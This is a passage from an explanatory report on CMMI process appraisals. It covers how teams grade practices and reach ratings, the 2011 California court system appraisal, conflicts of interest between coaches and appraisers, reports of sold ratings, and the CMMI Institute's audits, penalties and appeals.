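| Not Yet | Not Yet | None, because the project has not reached that stage |

The appraisal team must decide what is "adequate" and what is a weakness. Dalton compares Fully Met to an A on a college paper and Largely Met to a B. His examples of Largely Met include a team that estimates its work with "planning poker", a group estimating game, where it may not make sense to do so. Another lead appraiser might see no weakness there, since the model lets organizations choose their own methods.

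In a SCAMPI appraisal, the team graded a practice in each sampled project and then combined the grades into one for the whole unit. If every project had fully implemented the practice, the unit's grade was Fully Implemented. If some had fully implemented it and others largely, the grade was Largely Implemented. If at least one project had fully or largely implemented it and another had done so only partially or not at all, the team chose between Largely and Partially Implemented after considering how much harm the weaknesses did. Projects marked Not Yet did not affect the result.

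Much can depend on this choice. Suppose the payroll unit must estimate its work and record its reasoning, and the team examines three projects.

- **The tax project** has detailed estimates with reasons, and its manager explains them well. The team grades it Fully Implemented.
- **The pensions project** has similar estimates, but a few lack reasons. The team grades it Largely Implemented.
- **The timesheet project** has a page of numbers. Its manager says they come from experience, and nobody can reconstruct them. The team decides that the page is not an adequate estimate and grades the project Partially Implemented.

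The rule now allows either grade for the unit. One team member might argue that the timesheet project is small and nearly finished, and that the other two show how the unit normally works. Another might argue that the project has missed three deadlines because of its estimates, so the practice has failed where it was needed most. The unit can still get its level if the team settles on Largely Implemented, but not if it settles on Partially Implemented. Both views are reasonable, so two competent teams could give the same unit different levels on the same evidence.

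The result also depends on the sample. If the timesheet project had not been selected, the rule would have required Largely Implemented, and the team would have had nothing to debate.

### Consensus

The team decides by consensus instead of voting. Large teams may split into "mini-teams" that each examine some of the practice areas. Every member of a mini-team has to review and judge all the areas assigned to it. The CMMI Institute says that all members need to understand the evidence and the concepts behind it for the full team to reach consensus.

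This is hardest at levels 4 and 5, where team members must judge statistical work. The CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Experience and Training Requirements* (2021) therefore requires everyone who judges practices at these levels to have a year's relevant experience. If the team does not use mini-teams, the requirement applies to every member, and the lead appraiser's experience cannot make up for a colleague's lack of it.

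Because the team must reach consensus, members have to explain their views, and one who has noticed something important can change the others' minds. But the final grade does not show whether the team agreed at once or after a long argument. Members may also defer to the lead appraiser, who usually knows the model best, or hesitate to criticize the unit if they work there. If members recorded their own grades before the discussion, the institute could measure how often trained people disagree about the same evidence.

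### From practices to a level

Under SCAMPI, each practice area (then called a process area) had several goals, each with its own practices. All of a goal's practices had to be at least Largely Implemented, but even then the team could rate the goal unsatisfied if the remaining weaknesses together did enough harm. A unit reached a maturity level by satisfying every goal in every process area that the level required.

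Version 2.0 removed goals. Each practice area now has "practice groups" numbered by level, and a unit must satisfy every group its target level requires (Ask the CMMI Appraiser, *how do maturity levels work in cmmi*, 2018). Dalton notes that a unit can have some Largely Met practices at any level from 2 to 5, though "there are caveats."

Unlike the 1987 method, neither version averages the results, so excellent planning cannot make up for a failure in testing. This suits a buyer who wants to know that a supplier has no serious gaps, but it also makes the level sensitive to single judgments. Suppose a team grades 300 practices in a unit that deserves to pass, and has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one. If these errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the team wrongly fails at least one practice.

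The unit could get most of these errors corrected, because it can respond to a provisional finding by pointing to evidence that the team missed. When the team is too generous, the unit has no reason to complain and the buyer is not present to object. The method is therefore better at correcting harsh mistakes than lenient ones.

### What the team must report

The team's final findings must include every weakness. The CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Findings* defines a weakness as a missing or ineffective process for carrying out a practice. It bars lead appraisers from presenting a weakness as an "improvement opportunity", a milder, optional category. The institute considers a unit with no weaknesses theoretically possible but very rare. Strengths must be exemplary or noteworthy, so a lead appraiser may not list practices that merely meet the standard.

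Lead appraisers also complete a performance report for every appraised organization, as the CMMI Institute notes, and the team verifies its data.

The CMMI Institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* requires the results package sent to the institute to include the grades for each sampled project and support function, along with the findings behind them. This level of detail is a recent requirement. In the payroll example, the institute's reviewers could see that the team had marked down the timesheet project but not the whole unit, and could ask why. They can also request a summary of the evidence, but the team that made the judgment writes it, so it will not usually reveal that the team misread a document. Reviewers can therefore check the team's reasoning more easily than its facts.

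### The California court appraisal

Few full appraisal reports are public. One that is public concerns the California Court Case Management System, a single system that the state's trial courts were meant to share. Since 2007, Deloitte Consulting had been developing the latest version, which had about six million lines of code. Serious quality problems came to light around the end of 2009 and delayed the project by about a year. The courts' administrators then hired Integrated System Diagnostics to carry out a SCAMPI Class A appraisal and find out whether Deloitte had used suitable development processes.

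Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) describes an unusually independent appraisal. The sponsor, Mark Moore, managed the program for the courts, so the customer had commissioned the appraisal of its supplier, Deloitte. All four team members came from outside Deloitte, and together they had taken part in at least 170 appraisals. One was a Paul Byrnes. The version 1.3 rulebook, Busby, Buttles-Valdez and colleagues' *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI) A, Version 1.3*, also lists a Paul Byrnes as an author.

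The organizational unit was the project itself, so the team did not have to sample projects. Over five days in August 2011, the team examined 17 process areas, all but one of those for levels 2 and 3, and graded 336 practices in them.

| Grade | Share of practices | Number of practices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Implemented | 76% | 255 |
| Largely Implemented | 8% | 27 |
| Partially Implemented | 16% | 54 |
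| Not Implemented | 0% | 0 |

The project did not reach level 3. About 84% of its practices were good enough, which would have cleared the 80% threshold in the 1987 questionnaire, but SCAMPI had no such threshold.

Three weaknesses affected many process areas. The project did not monitor its processes consistently, had stopped auditing them for several years, and did not routinely collect lessons for improvement. Each was a failure in a "generic practice", which applied to every process area, so one weakness could count against the project up to 17 times. The team expected 12 of the 17 areas to pass if Deloitte dealt with these problems, leaving five still short of level 3.

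Measurement was the team's top priority. Deloitte's measurement plan often lacked instructions for analyzing the data, and managers did not use its warning thresholds to decide when to act. The project had also left its store of measurement data largely empty for years, so when it re-estimated its work in 2010, it relied on "best guesses" instead of past results. The team noted that Deloitte was now watching the project almost constantly and keeping it on track, but that this took a lot of staff time.

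Configuration management shows how strict the rules could be. The project had good tools for tracking versions and used them well, and the team rated the business risk as low. But the team found little evidence of routine audits, so the area did not pass. The team thought Deloitte could fix this within months. It also complained that much of the evidence arrived very late, which made the area harder to judge.

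For each process area, the appraisers said that a similarly experienced team would very likely document the same issues. No second team repeated the appraisal, so this claim was not tested.

On September 9, the courts' administrators sent the results to state legislators, along with a separate review of the software by K3 Solutions. K3 had tested parts of the system and examined samples of its code, and concluded that the system would perform as designed. The cover letter, in the Judicial Council of California's *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011), began its significant findings by describing the system's architecture as sound and discussed the gaps in Deloitte's processes only later. A one-page summary of the reports mentioned gaps but left out that the project had missed level 3.

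The two reviews were compatible. K3 examined the software, while the appraisers examined how Deloitte had managed the work, and a team can produce working software inefficiently. In March 2012, the Judicial Council stopped the statewide rollout, mainly because of cuts to the courts' budget, so K3's prediction was never tested in statewide use.

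## Who pays for a rating, and the rules on conflicts of interest

The organization that wants the rating usually chooses and pays the appraisers. In the California appraisal, the courts instead commissioned and paid for a review of their supplier. The CMMI Institute lets a firm appraise an organization it has coached, as long as the people involved disclose the conflict of interest and try to limit its effects.

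### Contracts and payments

An appraisal sponsor makes one contract with the CMMI Institute and another with one of the institute's partners. The institute's sponsor agreement, last revised in August 2025, makes the sponsor responsible for choosing the partner, checking the lead appraiser's certification and paying for the appraisal. The institute accepts results only if the appraised organization has a written contract with a current partner.

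| Who pays | Who receives the money | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Appraised organization | Partner | The appraisal, and sometimes courses and coaching |
| Appraised organization and team members | CMMI Institute | Licenses to read the model |
| Partner | Lead appraiser | Leading the appraisal |
| Partner | CMMI Institute | Observation of each new lead appraiser |
| Lead appraiser or partner | CMMI Institute | Courses, exams and certification fees |

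The buyer who later relies on the rating normally pays for none of this.

In 2004, Koch put the price of an assessment at about $100,000 and the cost of building the processes behind a high rating at many times that. There appears to be no public list of what partners pay for their licenses. The CMMI Institute's *Policies* page lists 26 policies, and none has partner fees or conflicts of interest in its title.

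Having to pay to read the model annoys some clients. Since August 2025, the appraised organization and each member of the appraisal team have needed at least one license each. One reader of Ask the CMMI Appraiser had heard from a consultant that only an enterprise license was acceptable, although an individual license also satisfies the sponsor agreement. The blog's reply, *ISACA Changes their IP policy regarding CMMI* (2025), pointed out that many of the practices were the same as in version 1.3, which had been practically in the public domain because taxpayers had funded it.

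Partners need a steady supply of clients because the CMMI Institute requires each of them to deliver a minimum number of appraisals or courses every year (*Become a Licensed CMMI Partner*). The same page reports more than 14,000 appraisals in three years, or roughly 16 a year for each of the 300 or so partners. A partner known for strictness has to meet its minimum too, even though clients can choose another partner.

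A lead appraiser depends on both the CMMI Institute and the partner, the firm whose sponsorship keeps the appraiser's certificate valid. The *CMMI Certification Program Agreement* (2025) allows the institute to suspend anyone who owes it fees, and to end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Denying a client its level may anger the partner. The institute may take away the certificate of an appraiser who gives in to the client, but only if it finds out.

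### When the coach is also the appraiser

The same firm, and even the same person, may coach a client and then lead its appraisal. The lead appraiser Henry Schneider confirmed this on his blog in *Can the Same Firm Provide CMMI Consulting & SCAMPI A Services?* (2009), when the SEI ran the scheme. The current code of conduct still allows for people evaluating their own or their firm's work, but they must tell everyone affected and act to reduce the impact. The licensed rulebook may set stricter limits.

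Schneider thought a lead appraiser could ethically help a client prepare for an appraisal by training its staff, pointing out weaknesses or reviewing the evidence it planned to submit, but saw a clear conflict if the lead appraiser had written the client's processes. Jeff Dalton was stricter in *We like our consultant, and want him to be our Lead Appraiser* (2011), and thought it probably inappropriate for someone who "prepares" a client's teams for appraisals to lead one. Both were experienced lead appraisers working under the SEI, but they disagreed about preparing clients, which is an ordinary part of a coach's work.

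A coach who gives advice but writes none of the client's documents still has a conflict of interest. Suppose a coach advises the payroll unit to record the reasons for its estimates on a one-page form, and the unit designs the form itself. A year later, the same coach leads the appraisal and finds that the form leaves out something important. Reporting the weakness means telling the client that the advice it paid for was poor. Schneider described a similar problem for a lead appraiser whose colleagues had advised the client. The appraiser would be torn between reporting the weakness and protecting the firm, and the client might sue if it missed the level because of the weakness.

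The coach may also fail to notice the problem, since someone who thought the form adequate a year ago probably still does. Disclosure does little to prevent this kind of error.

Some other schemes bar assessment firms from consulting for clients they assess. The US defense cybersecurity program is one of them, according to Smithers' *Why a CMMC Assessor Cannot Offer Consultation Services to the Same Company*.

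Many clients also hire a consultancy that is not a CMMI partner, and the consultancy may find the lead appraiser for them. The CMMI Institute's *Working with Consultancies* (2018) says that the institute has no direct relationship with these firms and does not oversee them. The institute therefore requires the partner to contract directly with the appraised organization, because a consultancy acting as the only go-between would create an "unavoidable conflict of interest". The lead appraiser must also deal directly with the sponsor, in person or otherwise, rather than leave this to the consultancy.

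Even so, the consultancy's employees may join the appraisal team. The institute warns that this conflict may be impossible to mitigate properly, since the consultancy has a stake in its client's success. It lets the lead appraiser decide whether to include them, but the lead appraiser must record the risk in the appraisal plan. The institute also strongly recommends against using the consultancy's interpreters, who could alter what the client's staff say before the lead appraiser hears it.

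### Whether an employee may lead the appraisal

In 2004, a company could use its own lead appraisers to rate itself and then advertise the result. By 2008, the SEI required a lead appraiser from an external organization for a Class A appraisal if the company meant to publish the result or use it in a Defense Department bid. Schneider's *Appraising Your Own Organization* (2008) quotes this rule, which applied to version 1.2.

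The rule counted lead appraisers as external even if they came from another part of the same company, such as its headquarters, as long as that part had separate management. A large defense contractor could therefore keep its appraisals in-house, even though its headquarters would benefit if one of its divisions won a contract.

Today, the institute limits when candidates may appraise their own organization. Its public policies do not appear to set an equivalent rule for people already certified, though the licensed rulebook may. Every sponsor must contract with a partner, but a company can itself be a partner, so this does not guarantee independence. A commenter on Schneider's blog, the legal representative of a firm that was also a CMMI partner, asked whether this created a conflict. Schneider replied that conflicts do not stop anyone from leading an appraisal, but that the appraiser must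 document them and plan how to reduce the risk.

The rest of the team can include employees, within limits. Dalton (2011) listed those that applied in the SCAMPI period. Neither the sponsor nor a senior manager in charge of the whole unit could join the team. People who had written the processes could not make up most of it. Managers of the people being interviewed were supposed to stay off the team, and no team member was supposed to report to another. The 2025 sponsor agreement still bars the sponsor from joining the team.

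These limits keep the most powerful people off the team but do not remove the pressure on its ordinary employees.

### The Code of Professional Conduct

The SEI was developing a code of ethics for appraisers in 2004 and had one in force by 2008. The CMMI Institute issued its own in May 2015 and revised it in June 2024 and June 2025. Its *CMMI Code of Professional Conduct* (2025) has six principles.

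| Principle | Examples of what the code requires or forbids |
|---|---|
| Professionalism | Obey laws on bribery, exports and privacy. Pay bills on time. |
| Objectivity | Avoid conflicts of interest where possible, and disclose and limit the rest. |
| Confidentiality | Protect a customer's information, even after the work ends. |
| Adherence to CMMI materials and methods | Do not predict a level before or during an appraisal. Do not coach people to mislead the team or create documents that the organization does not use. |
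| Information integrity | Do not knowingly overlook evidence. Do not pose as a team member or fill in someone else's feedback form. |
| Respect for intellectual property | Get permission before copying or changing CMMI material. |

The code binds partners, interpreters, everyone who holds or seeks a CMMI certification, and anyone with a license to read the model, which now includes every team member. Sponsors and the employees who coordinate appraisals for them must obey it too, which matters because the pressure often comes from the client. Managers like those who coached developers before David Constant's interviews would now break the code themselves if they told staff, on a sponsor's behalf, to give false answers.

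A consultancy whose staff have no CMMI license or certificate may not be bound by the code. The institute can punish violations with anything from a warning to the loss of a certificate or license, but such a firm has no certificate or license for it to revoke.

The ban on predicting levels is narrow. A lead appraiser may not promise a client level 3, but the appraisal plan can name level 3 as the target, and the client can hold a rehearsal first. A sensible client will delay the full appraisal until it expects to pass. This is legitimate and may well lead the unit to fix real problems, but it also means both sides often have a good idea of the result before the team examines any evidence.

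Under the code, people should avoid conflicts of interest "whenever possible". If they cannot, they must disclose the conflict to those affected, including the institute and the customer, and act to reduce or remove it. The lead appraiser records the conflict and the remedy in the appraisal plan, which the sponsor signs.

In this code, "customer" means whoever orders the service from the partner, usually the appraised organization. The list of people to inform does not include the buyer that will rely on the rating. The customer and the lead appraiser may both be comfortable with an arrangement that would worry the buyer, and the buyer may never hear of it.

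The code defines a conflict of interest as competing priorities, loyalties or commitments that could compromise objectivity. Taking a fee from the organization being appraised seems to fit this definition, but the code does not discuss it. If lead appraisers had to treat the fee as a conflict, nearly every appraisal plan would have to list one.

### Evidence that people have sold ratings

The best-known evidence comes from Koch's 2004 article and concerns events under the SEI. Jane Smith had already concluded from early discussions that a company was only at level 1 when, in about 1994, an executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but the company still got the rating.

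Koch also found more recent complaints. A lead appraiser with the same surname, Frank Koch of the consultancy Process Strategies, said that some Chinese consulting companies had promised clients a level and then expected him to award it. He called the practice "selling a rating" and refused to work for certain firms. Will Hayes, who managed quality for the SEI's appraisal program, acknowledged only one recent case of the SEI revoking an appraiser's license, for improperly awarding a level 4.

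These accounts show that some people tried to buy ratings and that at least one appraiser lost a license for awarding a level improperly, but not how often this happened. Smith's story comes from one anonymous witness, and lead appraisers who complain about colleagues also compete with them. The SEI's single case is also weak evidence of how common the practice was, because neither a client who buys a rating nor the appraiser who sells it has any reason to report it.

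Later evidence comes mostly from the CMMI Institute itself. Its *Appraisal Teams* describes an appraisal in which the client's consultancy had supplied the team members, who reported more than 25 years of combined experience in the field. When an auditor met them, most were so young that this seemed unlikely. The lead appraiser should have noticed before the conduct phase. The institute dates this guidance to July 2025 on its *Quality Tips* page but warns that some of the tips are older than version 2.0, so the case may be several years old.

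Some companies forge a certificate instead of getting an appraisal. The CMMI Institute receives frequent reports of such forgeries, often from people checking bids, according to its *False CMMI Certification* (2018). The forgeries show how much some bidders want a rating, though they do not implicate lead appraisers.

The institute has little reason to exaggerate misconduct in its own scheme, so these examples are more convincing than rumors from competitors. In them, as in Frank Koch's complaint, a consultancy with a stake in the result tried to influence the appraisal. But the institute gives no totals, so the examples don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2004.

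In *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (2004), Presson, a practitioner at ITS Services, blamed buyers for "garbage results" because they demanded a level without understanding it. He described a company that requested a level 4 appraisal and, when asked why it felt ready, answered, "Because we're profitable!" Its representative did not understand even the principles of level 2. Presson wanted buyers to ask who had paid the appraiser and whether the rest of the team came from outside.

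### Who bears the cost of a wrong rating

Under the sponsor agreement, the institute's decisions about an appraisal are final and binding on the appraised organization. The organization gives up claims over lost profits and opportunities, and the institute's total liability for anything else is at most $100. Illinois law governs the agreement. The organization may sue only in Chicago, but the institute may also sue in the organization's own country.

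Suppose the institute wrongly rejects the payroll unit's appraisal, and the unit loses a $2 million contract that required level 3. If a court enforced the agreement as written, the unit would recover nothing for the lost contract. It might also owe the institute money, because it has agreed to cover the institute's legal costs from any claim over the appraisal, including one by the partner or the lead appraiser. Lead appraisers make a similar promise in their own agreement with the institute.

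This protection benefits buyers by letting the institute reject a doubtful rating without worrying that a disappointed client will sue for millions. But it also leaves the institute with little to lose financially from accepting a bad one, apart from the damage to its reputation if people find out.

A buyer misled by a rating has not signed the sponsor agreement and usually has no contract with the institute or the partner, so it would need some other legal basis for a claim. The lead appraiser and the partner are accountable to the institute for the outcome of an appraisal, but whether either would have to compensate a buyer depends on local law and on their contracts.

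### Whether the goal of improvement justifies close ties

Lead appraisers have a serious argument for working closely with clients. When a reader's boss objected that an "audit" by the organization's own consultant would not be objective, Dalton replied that an appraisal is not an audit. Dalton said an appraisal is meant to find an organization's strengths and weaknesses, which is much easier for someone who already knows the organization, and called bringing in a stranger "a recipe for waste and disaster".

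Insiders are also useful on the team because they know where the documents are and can tell when a written procedure has little to do with daily work. They stay after the appraisal and can help fix the problems it found. In *We want our consultant on our Appraisal team* (2011), Dalton said that a good consultant was skilled at building consensus and should be on the team, but that someone who had written the processes should not evaluate them.

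This argument is convincing if a company wants an appraisal only to improve its own work. Deceiving itself about its weaknesses would mostly harm the company itself, so it has reason to choose a frank appraiser. But the same appraisal can also win contracts. The Software Engineering Institute designed SCAMPI in 2001 for both uses, and a 2024 CMMI Institute brochure still advertises appraisals as a way to improve and to meet contractual requirements. A company that needs level 3 for a bid gains from a lenient appraiser, and the buyer bears much of the risk.

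The two uses can also conflict. According to the CMMI Institute's *Introduction to CMMI Appraisals*, taken from the version 1.3 rulebook, organizations benefit from a level only when they focus on wider objectives and not on the level itself. A buyer who requires level 3 to bid encourages them to focus on the level.

The California appraisal is some evidence against Dalton's warning about strangers, since a team of outsiders identified weaknesses in detail within five days. But the team was unusually experienced and had only one project to examine, so other teams might find the same work harder.

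The institute could keep the benefits of close ties without letting them influence ratings. Coaches and employees could lead evaluation appraisals, which give no rating, while people with no ties to the client carried out benchmark appraisals. Employees could still find documents and explain how the unit works, but would not help decide the grades. Similarly, the SEI's 2008 rule required an external lead appraiser only when the result would be public or used in a defense bid.

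The main objection to independent teams is cost. A client that now supplies three of the four team members would have to hire three more outsiders. At the $275 an hour that the institute lists for observers, three people working five eight-hour days would cost $33,000, before travel. That would be a heavy expense for many of the small units that make up most of CMMI's clients. Independent teams would still depend on the client for their fee.

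Presson proposed that buyers sponsor appraisals and focus them on the risks of the work they wanted done. The current sponsor agreement allows this. It would give the appraiser a client that wants to hear about weaknesses, but a supplier with ten customers might then face ten appraisals, each with its own scope. One rating that every customer accepts is much cheaper, and the supplier has the strongest reason to pay for it. Buyers can still do some checking of their own when the supplier pays. In *Maintain control*, an editorial for government agencies, Temin advised asking whether the developers who earned the rating still worked for the company and would be on the agency's project.

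## How appraisals are reviewed and audited, and how appraisers are disciplined

Buyers rarely see the evidence behind a rating, so they depend on the CMMI Institute to check it. The institute reviews the records of each appraisal, audits some appraisals more closely, and can reject a result or revoke a lead appraiser's certificate. But it does not appear to publish how many appraisals it audits or how many people it has disciplined, so outsiders cannot tell how risky it is to inflate a rating.

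### The quality review

The institute learns about an appraisal about a month before the team starts work, so it has time to choose the appraisal for an audit. Suppose the payroll unit's conduct phase begins on June 1. Under the CMMI Institute's rules for its online appraisal system, the lead appraiser must create a record by April 27 to get a computer-drawn sample. They must enter details such as the sponsor, the unit's name and the location by May 2, the team members by May 25, and everything except the ratings by May 31.

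After the appraisal, the lead appraiser submits the results, and the institute normally reviews them within 30 days. It may accept them, ask questions or open an audit, which can take longer. The SEI had the same limit in 2007, but Hayes explained that the 30 days began only when the lead appraiser had completed every required field. Shortly before version 3.0 of the model came out, ISACA's *CMMI Performance Continues to Impress, Improve* reported a significant cut in review time. Faster reviews help clients with bid deadlines, provided the reviews are still as thorough.

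Many of the problems that reviewers find are clerical. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal System (CAS)* (2020) lists three common reporting issues, including the lead appraiser's required estimate of how much work an appraisal takes for the team and the unit's staff. If lead appraisers submit findings in a language other than English, the CMMI Institute will not accept the appraisal until they provide a translation.

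Poor planning and conflicts of interest could also affect the rating. According to the CMMI Institute's *Planning and Preparing*, most lead appraisers spend at least six weeks planning a benchmark appraisal, but some plan too little, often because the sponsor or the sponsor's consultant wants a quick result. A handful of lead appraisers showed the institute emails from consultants who wanted level 3 appraisals with only three days on site. Reviewers have also found plans that reuse the same list of risks from one appraisal to the next, and mini-teams that included employees whose own work was being judged. When asked about this, lead appraisers often replied that these employees had not examined the practice areas they worked in, which breaks the rule that every member of a mini-team must examine all of its areas.

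At levels 4 and 5, reviewers also check whether the team understands statistics. The CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Experience Requirements for High Maturity Mini-Teams*, written for the older SCAMPI method, describes plans that listed no high maturity experience for people assigned to judge practices at those levels. In some cases the lead appraiser had failed to record their experience, and in others had misunderstood the rule. The institute treats an appraisal as invalid if the team does not meet the requirements.

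Reviewers can catch these problems because they appear in the plan or the record, but they are less likely to catch a lenient appraisal with tidy records.

### Audits

Under the audit policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) series, auditors may watch an appraisal, read documents and interview people who took part. The institute chooses some appraisals at random and audits others because of a complaint or a concern about quality or ethics. An audit can take place before, during or after the appraisal, and is virtual unless the institute agrees otherwise. The CMMI Institute's *Appeals* page describes the auditors as independent contractors. They work from a guide, which also refers to generally accepted auditing standards, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Resource Center* (2025).

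The lead appraiser must tell the sponsor about the audit, help the auditor get the unit's documents and hand over the contract between the partner and the client. If the lead appraiser traveled to the appraisal, the auditor can ask for proof, such as an airline ticket or a hotel invoice, to help confirm that the lead appraiser was there.

The CMMI Institute has found some serious problems, including appraisals in which the evidence did not belong to the organization being appraised. If it decides that someone knowingly accepted fraudulent evidence to help a client, it rejects the appraisal and may also end the lead appraiser's certification and the partner's license. In audits and reviews, it has also found more routine problems, such as some team leaders not consistently following the rules for presenting findings.

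When a concern about quality or ethics leads to an audit, the institute may also stop processing other appraisals from the same lead appraiser and the same partner. A long delay could affect several clients who have done nothing wrong. The risk of such a halt gives partners a strong reason to supervise their lead appraisers, but it can also harm an innocent partner before the institute decides the case.

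The institute says that audits are meant to mentor partners and improve their work. In 2007, when the SEI was expanding its audits, Hayes said they were meant to assure good practice, "not to mentor" as such. Mentoring probably makes lead appraisers more willing to discuss their mistakes, but it is less likely to worry someone who inflates ratings on purpose.

The CMMI Institute shares lessons from audits at conferences and in its quality tips, without naming the people or organizations involved. It still issues these tips, most recently in April 2026.

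### Common mistakes at levels 4 and 5

The institute pays special attention to levels 4 and 5. A unit can have plenty of data and impressive charts and still misunderstand them.

One mistake is to use specification limits in place of control limits. A specification limit is what a client or manager demands. Control limits are calculated from the unit's own data and show the range its process normally produces. Suppose the payroll unit usually fixes urgent faults in two to five days, and its contracts allow ten. A fix that takes eight days meets the contract, but a unit that uses control limits would notice that it is unusual and look for the cause. It might find that an important programmer has left, and could act before a later fix takes more than ten days and breaks a contract.

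The same mistake can also lead a unit to look for a one-off problem that does not exist. If fixes normally took between six and fourteen days, a twelve-day fix would break the contract, but nothing unusual would have happened. The unit would need to improve the way it fixes all faults.

Auditors have also found lead appraisers wrongly accepting simple tables as the models that a high maturity unit uses to predict its results. Hayes (2007), in *High Maturity Misconceptions*, gave the example of a table of expected defects in each phase of a project. The payroll unit might learn from such a table to expect 40 defects in design and 60 in coding, but not how to reduce them. A proper model links the result to a factor, preferably one the project can control, and gives a range of likely outcomes. For example, it might predict that 12 to 20 defects will reach a client at the current level of code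 review, but only 7 to 13 if the time spent on reviews is doubled. A manager could then decide whether the extra time was worthwhile.

Hayes also warned against mistaking luck for improvement. If a process normally fluctuates by 7% in either direction, a 5% gain may be due to chance. The unit should not introduce the change everywhere until it has better evidence.

The 2025 audit policy lists several of the mistakes that Hayes described in 2007. Lead appraisers may still make them often, but the institute last overhauled the policy in 2019, so the list may be based on older audits.

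### The SEI's crackdown on levels 4 and 5

From the beginning, the SEI reserved the right to discipline or remove lead appraisers, but longtime appraisers told Koch that it rarely did so in the early days. "We weren't chartered to be policemen," Hayes told Koch in 2004. By then the SEI was reviewing every CMMI appraisal for irregularities, but it would not tell buyers whether it had ever disciplined a particular appraiser.

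Some lead appraisers were breaking basic rules. In a talk titled *Lead Appraisers Gone Wild!*, an experienced lead appraiser who was also a candidate to observe others described seeing "a lot of bad habits". The speaker advised colleagues not to let team members fall asleep during interviews and reminded them of three things the rulebook already required: getting the sponsor to sign the plan, training the team, and checking the evidence before interviews began.

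The Defense Department had a more serious concern, that its suppliers did not always work as well as their ratings implied. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) describes a 2005 workshop, a 2006 government review and data collected by the agency that manages defense contracts. These inquiries found suppliers working below their rated levels and raised doubts about the quality and training of appraisers. They also found little agreement about levels 4 and 5. Some organizations managed only one small part of their work statistically, while others tried to manage all of it that way. Under the model, they were supposed to choose the parts that mattered most to their business.

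A supplier could have worked below its rated level even if its appraisal was accurate. Ratings did not expire then, so the supplier might have changed since its appraisal. Some suppliers also failed to use their appraised processes on new projects.

The department and its industry partners ordered changes, which the SEI began to introduce in 2006. *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals* (Hayes, 2006) announced that ratings would expire after three years. The SEI already checked the paperwork of every appraisal, but organizations could no longer advertise a rating or use it in a bid until the SEI had accepted it. Lead appraisers who wanted to award levels 4 and 5 had to earn a special certification, which included an oral exam.

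By November 2006, 121 people had applied for this certification. The SEI had scored 84 of the applications, passing 66 and failing 18. Of the 18 who failed, 13 appealed, and 9 of those passed. The SEI had invited everyone it rejected to answer more detailed questions, and the new answers may explain much of this high rate of reversal.

The SEI also tested its own scoring by having four people independently score the same ten applications. It used their disagreements to improve the scoring rules.

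In November 2007, Hayes reported that the SEI was hiring senior staff and planning more on-site audits. Its auditors would now attend during appraisals, because it had found visits afterward very challenging. Two months later, Dalton (2008) wrote that the SEI had promised to audit every level 4 and level 5 appraisal. It would look especially closely at units that tried to reach those levels in their first appraisal, because it believed competent and ethical lead appraisers would almost never recommend this. Dalton had worked with one company that was ready to do it, but considered such cases unusual.

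It is unclear how much these changes improved the ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2007 that appraisals had already become significantly more trustworthy, but the SEI was still retiring the old version of the model. The promise Dalton reported was stronger than the current policy, under which the institute aims to audit "as many appraisals as possible".

### Violations and penalties

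The corrective action policy, also in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) series, divides violations into four types.

| Type | What the person did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Misinterpreted a practice or practice area | Accepted a table of expected defects as a statistical model |
| Method | Skipped a required step of the appraisal or did it wrongly | Used team members who did not meet the requirements |
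| Policy | Broke one of the institute's policies | Submitted appraisal results late |
| Ethics | Broke the code of conduct | Guaranteed a client a level |

The institute scores each violation by how deliberate and serious it was and how often the person has done something similar, then uses professional judgment to choose a penalty. The policy does not include the points or their weights, so a lead appraiser cannot work out the likely penalty in advance.

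Intent is probably the hardest of these to judge. One lead appraiser might accept a table of defects because they do not understand statistics, and another because the client is pressuring them for level 4. Their records could look the same. An email from the client might show the difference, but someone would have to give it to the institute.

| Penalty | When the institute uses it | Effect on a lead appraiser |
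|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually for a first or less serious violation | May continue working, but risks a heavier penalty next time |
| Coaching | When the person needs help to correct or avoid a problem | May continue working, with advice from the institute |
| Probation | For repeated or more serious violations | May continue working, usually for three to six months with a mentor |
| Suspension | For repeated or more serious violations | May not lead appraisals, usually for three to six months |
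| Decertification | For serious violations | Loses the certificate and may not apply again |

The institute says it never chooses decertification first and tries to help people learn from their mistakes. It can also require extra training, take away credits toward renewal, reject the appraisal, or change or remove the public listing of a rating. If it rejects an appraisal, the lead appraiser must explain the reason to the sponsor, and the institute keeps its usage fee.

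A partner may lose its license if one of its lead appraisers loses a certificate, so one person's misconduct could end a small firm's CMMI business. The partner's other lead appraisers would then need to find a new partner, and the institute could refuse to let them.

### Complaints and appeals

Anyone may complain about a lead appraiser through the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Complaint Intake Form*, which requires an email address but not a name. The form also covers complaints about partners, interpreters and sponsors, including sponsors who pay late. It does not cover complaints about ISACA employees, so someone who believes the institute's staff have been too lenient with a partner cannot use it to report them.

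According to the CMMI Institute's *Complaints* page, ISACA has 15 days to decide whether a complaint qualifies. If it does, ISACA tells the people affected, investigates and may order an audit. The person accused then receives a draft report and has 30 days to respond. ISACA considers the response, decides whether to impose a penalty and sends the accused a final report. It tells other affected people only what they need to know to limit their own risks. The page lists no step for telling the person who complained about the outcome.

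Employees on the appraisal team are well placed to notice a problem, but they have good reasons not to report it. In a team of four, the lead appraiser might easily guess who made an anonymous complaint. The employee's own company could also lose its rating as a result.

The institute introduced appeals after hearing from its partners. People who have been under investigation can appeal on three grounds:

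- The penalty was too severe, or there were extenuating circumstances such as a serious illness.
- The institute got an important fact wrong or misinterpreted its rules.
- The auditor did not follow the audit process.

A fuller version of the CMMI Institute's *Appeals* page adds that people may appeal only once, within 45 days, and only if the penalty is probation or something more severe. A lead appraiser therefore cannot appeal a warning, even though a warning could lead to a harsher penalty for a later violation.

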